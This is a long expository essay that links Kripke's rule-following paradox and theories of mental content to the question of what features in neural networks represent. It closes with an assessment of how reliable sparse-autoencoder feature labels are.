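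To handle the error problem, Warren counts only the answers that Jones would give in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and would tend to give again on rechecking. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with Jones's thinking, such as mind-altering chemicals in the air, drunkenness, exhaustion or a bad hangover. Warren states these conditions without mentioning meaning, so the account is not circular.

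Warren's account deals well with slips made late at night. Smith is a harder case, because he gets 28 for 19 + 19 every time, even when sober and well rested. The account seems to imply that Smith doesn't mean addition. One might accept that about someone who could never be brought to see the mistake, but most people who forget to carry can be. Smith may be disposed to count 38 marbles after pushing two heaps of 19 together, and then to take back the 28. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections only work against theories that tie a word's meaning to an individual disposition to use it, and that a theory based on all of a speaker's dispositions together can survive them. Such a theory could take Smith's marble-counting into account, but it would have to explain why the counting outweighs the habit of writing 28.

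### Why those dispositions?

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following, revised in November 2026, Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu argue that Warren has not excluded the sceptic's hypothesis. Someone with all the dispositions Warren describes might mean addition and be answering correctly, or might mean one of infinitely many quus-like functions and be answering incorrectly, even when sober. To rule out the second possibility, it seems that the definition of a normal situation would have to require that the person means addition, which would make the theory circular.

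A defender of Warren can reply that if the theory is true, there is no such possibility. People can describe a glass of H2O that isn't water without contradicting themselves, and this does not show that water is something other than H2O. Miller and Sultanescu respond to a similar objection in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. They ask how anyone could specify the normal situations, without presupposing addition, so that Jones's dispositions determine addition and none of its rivals. But Warren does specify them without mentioning addition, in terms of drink, drugs and tiredness. We still need a reason to think that answers given in those situations determine meaning.

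Guardo makes this the main objection, and grants for the sake of argument that Warren's account assigns addition to "+". Jones, who is sober now, is disposed to answer 125 if asked while sober. Jones may also be disposed to answer 5 if asked while on LSD. Both dispositions would be facts about Jones as he actually is, so Guardo asks why only the first should fix what "+" means. Replying that the first gives the right answer would be circular, because 125 is right only if "+" means addition.

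Another reply is that the privileged answers are those Jones would give in ideal conditions. Guardo asks what makes conditions ideal. If they include a much longer life and a much larger brain, the answers no longer reflect the dispositions Jones actually has. If they include a long life and an endless supply of paper and pencils, Jones keeps the same brain, but some speakers will go on making mistakes that they can't correct. And anyone who picks a definition of "ideal" because the answers then match addition is again arguing in a circle.

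Guardo argues that it is fair to ask for a reason, because chemists can give one for identifying water with H2O. The structure of H2O explains why water freezes at 0°C and becomes less dense as it does so. Being sober does not explain in any comparable way why an answer is *correct*. This objection is harder for Warren than the one about quus-like functions, because Warren cannot meet it by showing that the theory assigns the right meanings. We trust sober, double-checked answers more when we want to find out what someone means. That makes them good evidence, but the sceptic has already granted Jones all the evidence there is.

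In a 2025 paper, Guardo later defended a kind of dispositionalism that no longer tries to derive standards of correctness from dispositions. David Lewis looked for the answer outside the speaker, and held that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quus.

### The community's answer

Kripke proposes a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf and compares it with Hume's treatment of causation. On this view, no fact about Jones of the kind the sceptic demands makes it true that Jones meant addition, but talk of meaning is not therefore pointless. The solution describes when people may say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what they gain by saying it, without trying to say what makes it true.

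A teacher will say a pupil means addition if the pupil's answers agree with other people's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if the mistakes look like slips in the procedure everyone uses. A pupil who answers 115 to 68 + 57 has forgotten to carry and needs a reminder. A pupil who answers 5 seems to be doing something else, and if repeated correction doesn't help, people will stop saying this pupil means addition. Judging who means addition is useful because people depend on one another's arithmetic. A shopper who orders 68 apples and then 57 more should avoid a grocer who makes the total 5. Kripke thinks the solution applies to people only as members of a community, because an isolated person has nobody to correct them.

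Kripke does not hold that the correct answer is whatever the community would give, which would just be a dispositional theory about a larger group. Communities are finite too, and all their members could make the same mistake. Wright (1984) holds that, on objective meaning, the community ultimately does no better than someone trying to speak a private language.

The solution avoids this difficulty but relies on a rule for when to say that someone means addition, and a sceptic can question that rule too. Perhaps the rule has always been to say it of people who agree with us before some time t and people who disagree with us afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with "Let's write a fugue!", a sentence that does not even purport to state a fact. The rule may be that Glenn can correctly say this whenever Glenn plans to write a fugue. Or it may be that this condition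 applies only until t, after which Glenn can correctly say it when planning to write a novel. Glenn's finite past fits both rules. Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller have all argued on similar grounds that anyone who denies that there are facts about meaning cannot then rely on rules for using sentences.

They have a strong case. Correction explains how people would discover a quus-speaker once the numbers got large enough, but it does not yet cover sums that nobody has done. George Wilson tries to save the solution by reading it differently. He holds that there are facts about meaning, but that they are not standards speakers picked out in advance, since what we mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics worry that this turns into subjectivism, where nothing makes a later use wrong if the speakers are happy with it.

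### Is the paradox a mistake?

John McDowell thinks that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who wanted to expose a mistake in the paradox rather than accept its conclusion. The mistake is to assume that understanding always involves interpreting. If whatever is in Jones's mind needs an interpretation before it can make 125 right and 5 wrong, then that interpretation needs one too, and so on without end. The sceptic used this regress to move from doubts about "plus" to doubts about "count". McDowell thinks that someone trained in arithmetic who hears "68 + 57" just understands it, without first choosing between readings of the plus sign.

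Barry Stroud adds that nobody could satisfy the sceptic's demand. The sceptic wants facts that a person could recognize before understanding any language, together with rules for getting from those facts to correct speech, but someone who understands nothing cannot use a rule.

This account convincingly explains why the Marble Rule fails and why its failure needn't alarm anyone, but it is less clear whether it removes the problem. Miller and Sultanescu point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one can drop every assumption about inner instructions and still ask what makes 125 the standard for Jones's use of "plus". McDowell would say that the question seems pressing only to someone who still makes the mistake. Miller and Sultanescu suspect that this reply assumes that a worthwhile answer would have to explain meaning in terms of something else.

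Some philosophers give up on explaining meaning in other terms but still try to say something informative about it. Miller argues that to mean addition is to intend to use "plus" in accordance with the standard for addition, and that it is a basic fact about Jones that the intention concerns addition and not quus. Jones can have such intentions because of training and the natural human tendency to respond to training in similar ways. Boghossian has raised a new puzzle for views like this. If following a rule means inferring what it requires in each case, and inferring is itself following a rule, then every inference requires a further inference. Miller replies, in the spirit of McDowell, that a trained person applies the rule directly, without inference.

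Hannah Ginsborg's view lies between this and dispositionalism. On her view, Jones is disposed to answer 125 and also takes that answer to be appropriate, in a basic sense that does not depend on first grasping a rule, so Jones has more than a bare habit. But more than one meaning may fit the pattern of answers Jones would find appropriate, just as more than one function fitted the answers Jones had already given.

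### Two puzzles with one construction

Kripke saw that grue could raise either problem. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of ‘Grue’*, quotes the passage, which uses the version of grue in which grue things turn from green to blue at t. Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. The question Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is who is to say that we did not mean grue by "green" all along, so that we should now call the sky "green" and not grass.

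People who disagree about Goodman's question expect different things to happen. If grass stays green after t, those who predicted it would be grue were wrong. People who disagree about Kripke's question can agree about the colour of the grass, the colour of the sky and everything anyone will ever say about them, and still disagree about whether calling the sky "green" would be a mistake.

Kowalenko thinks that the puzzles have more in common than this suggests, and redefines quus to show it. The new quus adds numbers below 57 and subtracts numbers of 57 or more. A partner function, quinus, subtracts the small numbers and adds the large ones. So 68 quus 57 is 11, and 68 quinus 57 is 125. Addition and quus are now symmetrical in the same way as green and grue. People who grew up with quus and quinus would have to define addition as quus for small numbers and quinus for large ones, and addition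 would look as contrived to them as quus does to us.

Kowalenko traces both puzzles to Hilary Putnam's argument that we can systematically change what the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. For example, suppose a theory ranks three people by height, with Joe the tallest, then Peter, then Carol. Its sentences remain true if the names refer instead to Everest, Kilimanjaro and Mont Blanc, and "taller" means "higher". If nothing rules out such changes, no fact makes "plus" mean addition, and no evidence can favour green over grue. Kowalenko concludes that philosophers need a single solution to all three puzzles.

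Kowalenko is right about the construction, but an answer to one puzzle may not answer the others. A gemologist who gives the grue hypothesis a very low prior can make a definite prediction, even if the prior still needs defending. But if we give a very low probability to the hypothesis that Jones meant quus, we still haven't said what would make that hypothesis false.

The two puzzles do connect once t arrives, because we can't tell whether a prediction about grue failed until we know what the person who made it meant. Someone might predict that the next emerald will be grue, look at a green one dug up after t, and announce that it is grue, as expected. Either they have misjudged the emerald or their word "grue" never meant what Goodman's does. Sydney Shoemaker argued that if nothing in their experience gives them a reason to stop calling emeralds "grue", we have to conclude that their word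 means something else.

Goodman's own solution similarly depends on meaning, because the appeal to entrenchment assumes that "green" already meant green. Dorst points out that this is the kind of fact Kripke's sceptic asks for. But answering the sceptic would not solve Goodman's riddle. If someone proved that "green" has always meant green, the gemologist would know precisely what each hypothesis predicts about the first emerald examined after t, but the observations in the notebook would still fit both hypotheses.

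## Does a network's behaviour settle what its feature stands for?

A trained network looks better placed than Jones, who has no disposition to answer when the numbers get too long. A network's weights stay the same after training, and it accepts inputs only up to a certain length. For each input it accepts, the weights determine one activation of each feature, whether or not anyone runs that input. Researchers who disagree about whether a feature would be active on some text can run the text and find out. Kripke's sceptic therefore cannot appeal to inputs beyond the network's capacity, at least on the question of what activates the feature.

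Nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of these facts, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. If a billion computers had each run a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have finished about 4 × 10^35. Most of the possible inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point in a text, there would still be 10^1,000 sensible texts of that length.

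So the evidential question remains as hard as before. But if someone had the complete list of activations, would that settle what the feature stands for?

### Activations, content and label

When people talk about "the dog feature", they may mean the inputs that activate it, the content it represents or the label a researcher has given it. The set of activating inputs depends on the threshold one chooses. If a feature in an image network has an activation of 9 on photographs of dogs, 4 on wolves and 0.5 on foxes, then all three animals activate it at a threshold of zero. A threshold of 1 excludes the foxes, and a threshold of 5 leaves only the dogs. The network itself may use no threshold and just pass the number on.

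A researcher's label for a feature can differ from what the feature stands for. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "dogs" and then finds it strongly active on a photograph of a wolf. If the feature always stood for something wider than dogs, the researcher should correct the label. If it stands for dogs, the network has mistaken a wolf for a dog, and an engineer may want to correct the network.

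Machine learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation", and in that sense a representation can't be wrong. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), contrasts this with the sense used by philosophers of cognitive science, in which representing something helps explain how a system succeeds or fails. People rely on this richer sense when they say that a network misread a word or mistook a wolf for a dog.

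A complete list of activations would rule out many rival accounts of what activates the feature. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but also the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. The two rules give different results for a picture of a dog with pointy ears, and the complete list would include the network's result for every such picture.

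But nobody could tell from the list which activations were mistakes. Call the set of activating inputs A and the extension of the feature's content C. The mistakes are false alarms, which are in A but not in C, and misses, which are in C but not in A. In the earlier example with 20 possible inputs, a complete list leaves one candidate for A, but all 1,048,576 possible extensions are still candidates for C, each with its own set of mistakes. Allowing at most one mistake leaves 21 candidates, and allowing at most two leaves 211. Choosing the candidate with the fewest mistakes would always pick A itself, and then the feature could never be wrong, so the standard for mistakes has to come from something other than the list.

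### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that even which function a machine computes depends on a standard for what counts as a malfunction. The lecture developed a long footnote in his book on Wittgenstein, but Burgess explains in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) that Kripke was now giving his own view.

Burgess illustrates the argument with "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Every physical machine has limited memory and eventually breaks down, so what a calculator does fits both multiplication and nultiplication. We can't settle which one it computes by saying that it would give the product if nothing went wrong, because going wrong means failing to do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no such notion. A calculator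 that showed zero for an enormous product would be faulty if it was supposed to multiply, but not if it was supposed to nultiply.

This rarely worries anyone, because people designed calculators to multiply. If the same object had fallen from the sky, there would be no designer's intention to appeal to. Kripke thought anyone who doesn't believe a god designed the brain has to treat the brain the same way.

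Stabler replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the usual definition of computing a function can meet Kripke's objection without circularity. Even if Stabler is right, this would not settle what a feature stands for, because a network can compute a function from photographs to numbers without the numbers standing for anything.

A neural network's designers settle part of the question. They wrote the program to multiply numbers by weights and add up the results, so if a faulty memory chip makes an activation come out as 700 instead of 7, that is an error by their standard. This is why it makes sense to talk about *the* activation for each input. But they didn't specify what any particular feature should detect. Features emerge during training, which scores the network's outputs but sets no target for the features between input and output. For example, a language model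 scores better the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, and an image classifier scores worse if it calls a wolf a dog.

### Dogs, and horses in bad light

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a closely related problem about minds in the 1980s. The simplest theory of content holds that a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since the paper has caused the state that cats usually cause, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. The same is true of every apparent error, because whatever causes the state becomes part of what it represents.

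Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a state that dogs cause, and that a horse also causes when the light is poor. The state might represent dogs, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. They add that the chain of causes includes not only the dog but also the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina. An image network receives only pixels, so one can likewise ask why a feature should represent dogs rather than certain arrangements of pixels.

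The problem also arises without errors. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Mick talks about a childhood dog, which reminds Scott of a childhood cat. Mick's talk causes Scott's thought, but the thought is about the cat, and Scott has not misperceived anything.

One possible answer is that the state represents whatever causes it in good conditions. That excludes the horse in bad light, but we then need a reason why those conditions settle what the state represents, just as Warren needed a reason why Jones's sober answers settle what "plus" means. Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, was "asymmetric dependency". Horses cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, horses would also stop, but dogs would still cause it if horses stopped, so the state represents dogs.

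It is less clear what Fodor's theory implies about the feature that is active on both cats and porcelain cats. If both activate it because of their shape, neither activation depends on the other, and the feature would seem to stand for the shape. But the shape activates the feature only through pixels, so it would take further argument to show that the feature stands for the shape rather than the pixels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fodor's theory applies to an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose senses are working properly. So Fodor, too, seems to need a standard for what counts as malfunction.

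### Content from function

Function-based theories take their standard from biology. A diseased pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. On the usual account, a part's function is whatever past parts of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is their function. If mental states have functions in this sense, a state can fail to perform its function, which makes error possible without a designer.

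Burgess denies that natural selection can supply purposes. He holds that a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood, but not that it is *for* pumping blood. Defenders of function-based theories can largely accept this, because they need only biology's ordinary distinction between a healthy organ and a diseased one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they do not claim that anyone intended the heart to pump or that it ought to.

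Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his strict sense of "indicate", a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door only if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings otherwise. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, a ringing bell would no longer indicate a visitor. It could still have the function of indicating one, so its ringing could misrepresent the situation.

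Dretske then found a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they made no error. Their evolutionary history fits both descriptions, since they helped the bacteria avoid oxygen by tracking the field.

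In 1986, Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can keep learning new signals of low oxygen, no fixed list of those signals can be what its internal state represents instead of low oxygen. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list of signals is complete. If a network's weights are fixed after training, its list is complete when training ends.

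Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by looking at its "consumer", the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger. Many splashes can be false alarms, as long as splashes coincided with danger often enough to explain why beavers dive when they hear one. On this view, a feature's content need not be whatever best fits its activations.

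Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas. For Shea, representations are internal states that have a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation, and interact in processes that help the system perform a task. The task becomes the system's function because natural selection or learning has stabilised it. His account suits networks better than a purely evolutionary one, since training is a form of learning.

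### The frog and Swampman

Frogs shoot out their tongues at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet rolling past. The state in its visual system misrepresents the pellet if it stands for food, but not if it stands for small dark moving things. Millikan's theory supports the food reading. It looks at the state's consumer, meaning the system that uses it, which here is the frog's system for catching prey. Snapping helped frogs to survive only when they caught something they could eat.

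The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the rival story, in which evolution selected the frog's eye for locating black dots. Flies look like black dots, so snapping at dots got the frogs fed. Both stories fit the same frogs, flies and meals. Marc Artiga writes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that this indeterminacy is a leading reason philosophers have come to think the whole project may fail.

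Millikan's appeal to benefit seems to explain why the content should not be black dots, but it may make the content too specific. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a hungry crow nearby, so the state might have to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Karen Neander and Peter Schulte object that theories like Millikan's conflict with the science of vision, according to which the brain represents visible surface features before anything invisible, such as whether a thing is nutritious.

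Paul Pietroski makes a similar point with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. On the hill they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski thinks that the kimu's new state represents red. On Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu has seen a snorf or could recognise one. Millikan accepts this result, but it is counterintuitive, since Pietroski points out that kimu would run happily towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf.

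The frog case also has a grue-like candidate. Every snap that fed an ancestral frog happened before 2100, so "food before 2100 and pebbles afterwards" fits the history of selection as well as "food" does. Millikan could reply that the snaps helped because they caught food, and that the date was irrelevant. This is a good reply, but like Warren's answer to grue, it assumes we can already tell a good explanation from a bad one.

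Training can leave open what a network feature stands for, as in the frog's case. The adjustments that produced the feature reduced the network's errors. If two properties always occurred together in the training data, tracking either one would have reduced those errors equally.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a different challenge in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact molecular copy of Davidson. This Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If what a state represents depends on its history, Swampman's states represent nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* opens with an informal survey of philosophers who favour natural explanations of the mind, and Swampman was the main reason they gave for not adopting a function-based theory.

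In principle, a random number generator could likewise produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. The two networks would then have the same activations on every input. Yet a strictly historical theory implies that only the trained network's features represent anything. Interpretability researchers would surely label both networks' features in the same way.

Defenders of historical theories can reply that our intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence. They compare their theories of content to the discovery that water is H2O, which nobody could have made by asking people what they would call water. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that he would acquire some by learning from feedback. The accidental network could not do this while its weights stayed the same. If people kept using it because it worked, that might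 count as a kind of selection. But then the content of a feature could change without any change in the network, which makes it hard to see how content could explain what the network did the day before.

### What later layers do with a feature

Millikan's focus on consumers applies to networks more easily than the evolutionary part of her theory. Suppose later layers use the feature that is active on cats and porcelain cats to predict purring and a need for food. Its activation on a porcelain cat will then lead to bad predictions, which is a reason to say that the feature represents cats and that this activation is an error. If later layers use the feature only to predict outlines, the same activation leads to good predictions, and the feature seems to represent a shape. If they use it for both, this approach may not pick out a single content.

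Harding turns the idea into a set of tests, which divide the network into the part that produces a pattern of activations and the "downstream system" that uses it. For the activations to represent a property, they must first carry information about it. Researchers can check this by training a probe, a small program, to predict the property from the activations alone, then testing it on new inputs.

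The downstream system must also use the information. To test this, a researcher alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while leaving information about other properties alone. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the change moves both to 50%, this is evidence that the model was using information about whether the subject was singular. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% would not be evidence of this, because the verb is still singular.

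Harding's last requirement is that misrepresentation be possible. In one example, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again trying to leave everything else unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

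This improves on a bare list of activations because it gives "mistake" a testable meaning. But the test depends on which other properties researchers hold constant, and they can't hold them all constant. Consider an invented property, "nounish", that belongs to nouns in sentences of up to 500 words and to verbs in longer ones. If no test sentence is longer than that, a probe for nouns works equally well as a probe for nounish words, and no change to the activations could affect one reading without affecting the other. Testing longer sentences would distinguish these two properties, but it wouldn't rule out every alternative of this kind.

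What counts as a mistake also depends on the task, which Harding lets the researcher choose. Suppose a character in a story keeps calling a wolf a dog, and a language model's dog feature is active throughout. That activation may be right for predicting the next word, but it is an error if the task is to answer a biologist's question about the animal. The model's history doesn't always settle which task matters, since developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further with other goals. Harding deliberately relies on a chosen task to avoid deciding whether a language model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to explain a particular success or failure. But it answers Kripke's question about a machine that falls from the sky by giving the machine an owner, whose purposes help determine the content.

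Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects tying representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down and ignores half the turns will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that a state carry information about something, that the system can exploit this information to behave robustly in relation to that thing, and that the state help cause the behaviour. A network's output may likewise be poor because later layers misused a correct representation. This matters for Harding's test for errors in a representation, which is whether correcting it improves the output. But without some connection to success, it is harder to say what makes a representation incorrect.

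Williams and colleagues leave open whether a feature's content depends on its inputs, its effects on outputs, its training examples or its relations to other features. On the last option, features would be more like dots on a map, each of which stands for a town partly because of where it lies among the others. They also doubt that a network has a single correct set of features. One widely used method finds more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and they recommend judging each set by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network. If they are right, there may be no answer to what "the" dog feature represents until someone chooses how to divide the network into features.

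Landau and Keren agree with Shea that the downstream use of a state matters, and suggest that asking about content apart from any task may make no sense. They therefore object to inferring what networks represent from similarities between their activations. Two networks might have exactly the same arrangement of activations for dogs and for horses in bad light, and the disjunction problem would still arise for both.

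### Doing without content

For many purposes, nobody needs to solve these problems. Landau and Keren think the ordinary engineering use of "representation" works well as it is, because researchers can describe, compare and alter a network's internal states without a theory of content. A researcher who wants to know when a feature will be active can treat its label as a prediction. If the feature is active on a wolf, "dogs" was a false prediction and "dogs and wolves" would have been a better one, whether or not the network made a mistake.

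The long record of disagreement about content supports this deflationary view. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that none of the theories based on information or function picks out contents as precise as those we usually ascribe to mental representations. The frog and bacteria cases support her claim. A deflationist can also keep most of what is useful in Harding's tests. They can say that the activation for "waltzes" resembled those for verbs, and that moving it closer to those for nouns changed the verdict on the sentence, without saying that BERT misrepresented the word.

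The deflationist can say that the feature was wrong about the word, or that someone fooled the network with a porcelain cat, only as shorthand for an output that somebody did not want. People who use labels to predict a network's behaviour may not need such claims to mean more than that. But they still have to predict activations on untested inputs, so they must choose among labels that fit all the inputs tested so far.

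## How often do things that agree on the tested cases differ elsewhere?

Most of the rival labels that fit every tested input are as contrived as "all dogs except Labradors born after next Tuesday", and counting them does not show how often ignoring them would lead to mistakes. To find that out, researchers have to take two things that match on one set of cases, such as a label and a feature or two copies of a network, and compare them on other cases.

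### What a label's score measures

Many of the features that researchers now label come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on the activations of the network they want to understand. They use it because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and approximates x by adding up a few of them:

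x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a feature, and the weight z in front of it is the feature's activation. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the weights at zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. In one of their settings, about 160 features are active on a typical token.

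They labelled 200 features chosen at random from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 test texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. It had to identify which texts activated the feature. The score is the share it got right, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average for a standard type of autoencoder was 0.90.

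This kind of test is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, a language model sees each text with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activated the feature. Simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, predicts the activations and takes more compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares all three with scores given by people. The rank correlation with the human scores (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

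The scores are repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard labelling test five times on a widely used Gemma autoencoder, and the scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. But a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other tests on artificial data whose true features were known, but could not check the labelling test this way because artificial data contain no natural language to describe.

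A label that scores 0.90 on a test where half the texts activate the feature may be much less reliable on ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 50 of every 10,000 snippets, and its label gives the wrong verdict on 10% of the activating snippets and 10% of the others. Someone who searched 10,000 snippets with this label would find 45 that activate the feature and 995 that don't, so only about 4% of the results would be right. A label that missed a fifth of the activating snippets but made no other errors would also score 0.90 on the test, and every snippet found with it would activate the feature.

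Random texts also make an easy test, since they seldom include the cases where a nearly correct label fails. If a feature is active on all dogs except Labradors, the label "dogs" will probably do well on 50 random texts, because hardly any will mention a Labrador.

### Features with exceptions

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, deliberately looked for text that resembles a feature's activating examples but does not activate it. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature, without any label, and asked for ten new snippets of the same kind. They then counted how many of the ten activated the feature. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored 0.9 or higher, 82 were active on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

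Tian and colleagues tested whether the new snippets were just poor imitations by showing people 62 that had failed to activate their features, mixed in with genuine activating snippets and unrelated ones. The judges found 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, almost the same as the 83% for genuine activating snippets. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

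So about 6% of well-labelled features missed half or more of the cases that seemed to belong with their examples. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features but left nearly four-fifths of them out of this estimate, either because the features were too rare or because shortening their examples often made them inactive. They acknowledge that this selection may favour simpler features, so the figure for all features could be higher.

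One known cause of such gaps is that training an autoencoder penalizes extra active features. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. It could use both on a text about algebra, but the penalty may lead it to use only the algebra feature. The "mathematics" feature is then active on mathematics except algebra, like a concept that covers "all dogs except Labradors". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

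When one label fails, another may still work. "Mathematics" is wrong about the feature, for example, but "mathematics except algebra" might be right about every input. In other cases the right label may be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues cite one argument that machines have concepts for which people have no words, and another that neurons which seem to respond to several unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern. If these arguments are right, some features that look erratic to a person may be regular.

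The best-known early warning came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The researchers chose a neuron in BERT's last layer, read the sentences from one dataset that activated it most, and found what looked like a single simple concept. When they used another dataset, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. The sentences from a dataset that activate a neuron most are only the best matches in that dataset, so a label could describe them accurately and still be wrong about the neuron. The researchers recommended testing labels on several datasets to catch this mistake.

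### Good labels for untrained networks

If labels describe what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should be hard to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the activations, and labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. In the smallest, labels for the trained networks scored higher.

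The random networks still had something for labels to describe, because each token always entered the network as the same list of numbers, and random weights largely preserved the differences between tokens' lists. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it appeared, the scores fell nearly to chance.

Many features of the random networks were active on a single word. One was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or Asics shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". A label such as "the word *trainers*" could predict very accurately when the first feature was active. The describing model instead wrote that this feature covered nouns for people who train others, along with units of measurement and abbreviations, although one of the three texts that activated it most was an advertisement for shoes.

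Despite this result, a high-scoring label can still be correct. The feature is active on "trainers", and anyone who only wants to predict its activations can use the label. But a label's accuracy is not evidence that training gave the network a concept. Heap and colleagues found a difference between the two kinds of network that did not show up in the scores. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate labels. The random networks' features remained simple at every layer.

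Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 when the directions could move freely. This small difference is limited evidence that learning adds little, because 37 degrees leaves room for learning and the part of the autoencoder that determines when each feature is active could still change freely. When they froze that part at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Learning which inputs should activate a feature therefore seems to matter a good deal, even if the final score is a poor measure of how much the autoencoder has learned.

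### The same data with a different seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, which depend on a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one with a counterpart in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the two features had similar directions both for reading the activations and for rebuilding them. By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, shared 42% of their features. Two larger ones trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

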